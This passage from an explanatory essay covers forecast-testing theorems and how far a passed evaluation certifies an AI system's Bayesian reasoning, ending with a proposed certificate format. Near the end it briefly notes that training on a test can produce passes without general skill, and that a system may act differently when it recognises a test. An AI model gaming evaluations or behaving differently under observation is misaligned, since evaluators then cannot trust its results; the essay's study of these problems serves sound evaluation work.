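*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of such a strategy. A forecaster passes the test if her forecast gave the observed series of outcomes a higher probability than a benchmark did. For ten coin flips with a fair coin as the benchmark, she picks one of the 1,024 possible series at random, gives it zero probability and spreads its probability over the others. She fails only if that series occurs, so her chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024.

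### Tests that an uninformed forecaster can't beat

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on how much the forecaster can compute. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a fast test in which the outcomes may spell out a number followed by its prime factors. If the correct factors appear and the forecaster had given them a very low probability, she fails. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because outcomes to which she gives a very low probability rarely occur. An uninformed forecaster could be sure of doing well only if she could factor the number. A language model may therefore be unable to carry out the uninformed forecaster's strategy for some tests, but simple tests like the ten coin flips require very little computation.

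Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the test run forever. The forecaster must state in advance the probability of every possible series, which also fixes what she would forecast after events that never happen. For example, if she predicts that a coin will land heads 70% of the time, she might pass only if the share of heads settles at 70%. A correct forecast passes with probability 1. However a forecaster randomises, she is certain to fail on uncountably many series, though those series could still be very improbable. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A version of the test that allows a small risk of rejecting a correct forecast can reject a wrong one in finite time, but can never pass anyone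 in finite time.

Pomatto keeps the deadline and instead restricts the processes that the tester considers possible. He proves that a test can then pass informed forecasters and resist uninformed ones, with error rates as low as the tester likes. This is possible exactly when a Bayesian with some prior over the allowed processes would make predictions very different from those of every allowed process. The test passes a forecaster if the outcomes were more probable under the forecast than under this Bayesian's predictions.

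Suppose the tester knows that the outcomes are flips of a coin with a fixed bias, and her imaginary Bayesian starts by treating every bias as equally likely. A forecaster who says the coin lands heads 70% of the time passes if 100 flips give 61 to 79 heads. If the forecast is right, this happens 96% of the time. If the forecaster is guessing and every bias is equally likely, then every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely too. Since 19 of those 101 numbers count as a pass, the forecaster passes about 19% of the time. More flips would widen the gap between these two probabilities.

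Restricting the processes doesn't always help. Pomatto shows that a test can work if the next outcome depends only on the current one, but not if the allowed processes are all those within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of a baseline process.

The coin test would also fail the imaginary Bayesian, because her predictions change as she learns and so don't match any coin with a fixed bias. A tester who allowed the forecasts of every such learner would be allowing all exchangeable processes, and Pomatto notes that no test with a deadline works for those. These tests detect whether a system knows the process, not whether it updates correctly, so a system could update perfectly from a vague prior and still count as uninformed.

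The table compares the main assumptions with the conditions of an AI evaluation.

| Result | Assumption | Does it hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | The forecaster randomises and sees each outcome before the next forecast | Only if the system samples its answers and the evaluator gives feedback |
| Sandroni | The test has a deadline | Yes |
| | The test passes correct forecasts under any process | Often for real events, but not if the evaluator knows the process |
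| | The forecaster knows the test and has unlimited computation | It may know a public test, but its computation is limited |
| Dekel and Feinberg | The forecaster states forecasts for every possible history | Nearly, because the evaluator can give copies of a fixed model any history that fits in a prompt |
| | The test can run for ever | No |
| Pomatto | The true process is on the tester's list | Yes if she generates the outcomes, otherwise uncertain |
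| | An uninformed forecaster judges a strategy by its worst case | Doubtful, because training usually rewards average performance |

The last assumption matters because Pomatto guarantees only that each uninformed strategy fails under *some* allowed process. If the evaluator always used a coin with a bias of 0.7, a system trained on her test could learn to say 0.7. She doesn't need this assumption if she draws the bias at random from the imaginary Bayesian's prior. An uninformed system will then usually fail, whatever strategy it uses.

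A known-posterior test avoids Sandroni's problem more directly, because the evaluator compares each answer with the correct probability instead of with the outcome. She can't do this for elections or scientific results, but she could compare the system with another forecaster. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test with a deadline can identify which of two forecasters is informed, without prior knowledge of the process. But the result assumes that one of them is informed, and an evaluator may not have an informed forecaster to compare with the system.

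### Two reasons to discount a pass

A pass is weaker evidence if the developer trained the system to do well on the test. In the opening example, suppose the training also covered unusual likelihoods, so that a system with no general method passes the new test 90% of the time instead of 30%. A pass then raises the probability of general Bayesian inference only to 0.90 ÷ 2.00 = 0.45. New questions don't necessarily solve this. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, suggests choosing problems published after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised those problems, but it may still have practised the format.

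Training on the score can also move an error to cases the score doesn't cover. For example, Atwell and colleagues trained a small model for consistency, and it came to defer less to users but more to strangers.

A pass is still some evidence when a model has trained on similar tasks, because practice can teach a general skill. For example, Qiu and colleagues gave models Bayesian training on flights, and the models' shopping choices also improved. An evaluator should therefore ask what the developer trained the model on and give most weight to tasks that differ from it.

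A system may also act differently when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models* describes an evaluation as measuring performance only under stated test conditions.

### What a certificate should state

An honest certificate would name the claim, the elicitation method, the likelihoods that the evaluator assumed, the range of tasks and the rival explanations that the test excluded. For Gemma-4-31B's success on the simple protein task, it might look like this:

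| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Answers fit Bayes' rule under the stated likelihoods (claim 2) |
| Elicitation method | Written probabilities, with reasoning turned on |
| Assumed likelihoods | Those implied by the attribute distributions in the prompt |
| Range of tasks | Invented proteins and up to six experiments, each of which reveals one attribute exactly |
| Rivals excluded | Stored answers; large, consistent overreaction or underreaction to the evidence |
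| Rivals not excluded | A system that applies Bayes' rule only when a prompt supplies the probabilities |

The entry for the elicitation method should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. *Large Language Models* advises asking how many tokens and samples a system used and what relevant tool calls it made. In the protein tasks, such details determined whether a system passed.

For each rival on the list, the certificate should give the evaluator's estimate of how often such a system would pass and explain where the estimate came from. It should also state how close an answer had to be to count as correct, how many tests the evaluator or developer ran, and how many the system failed. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's priors can then redo the calculation with her own.

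Such a narrow conclusion may disappoint a buyer who wants to know whether the system will reason well in a laboratory. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a capability score should be informative about a wide range of tasks and practical to measure. An evaluator can broaden the conclusion by adding tasks that the system would probably fail if one of the remaining rival explanations were true. For Gemma-4-31B, she could start with experiments whose likelihoods the model has to work out from a long record of past results.
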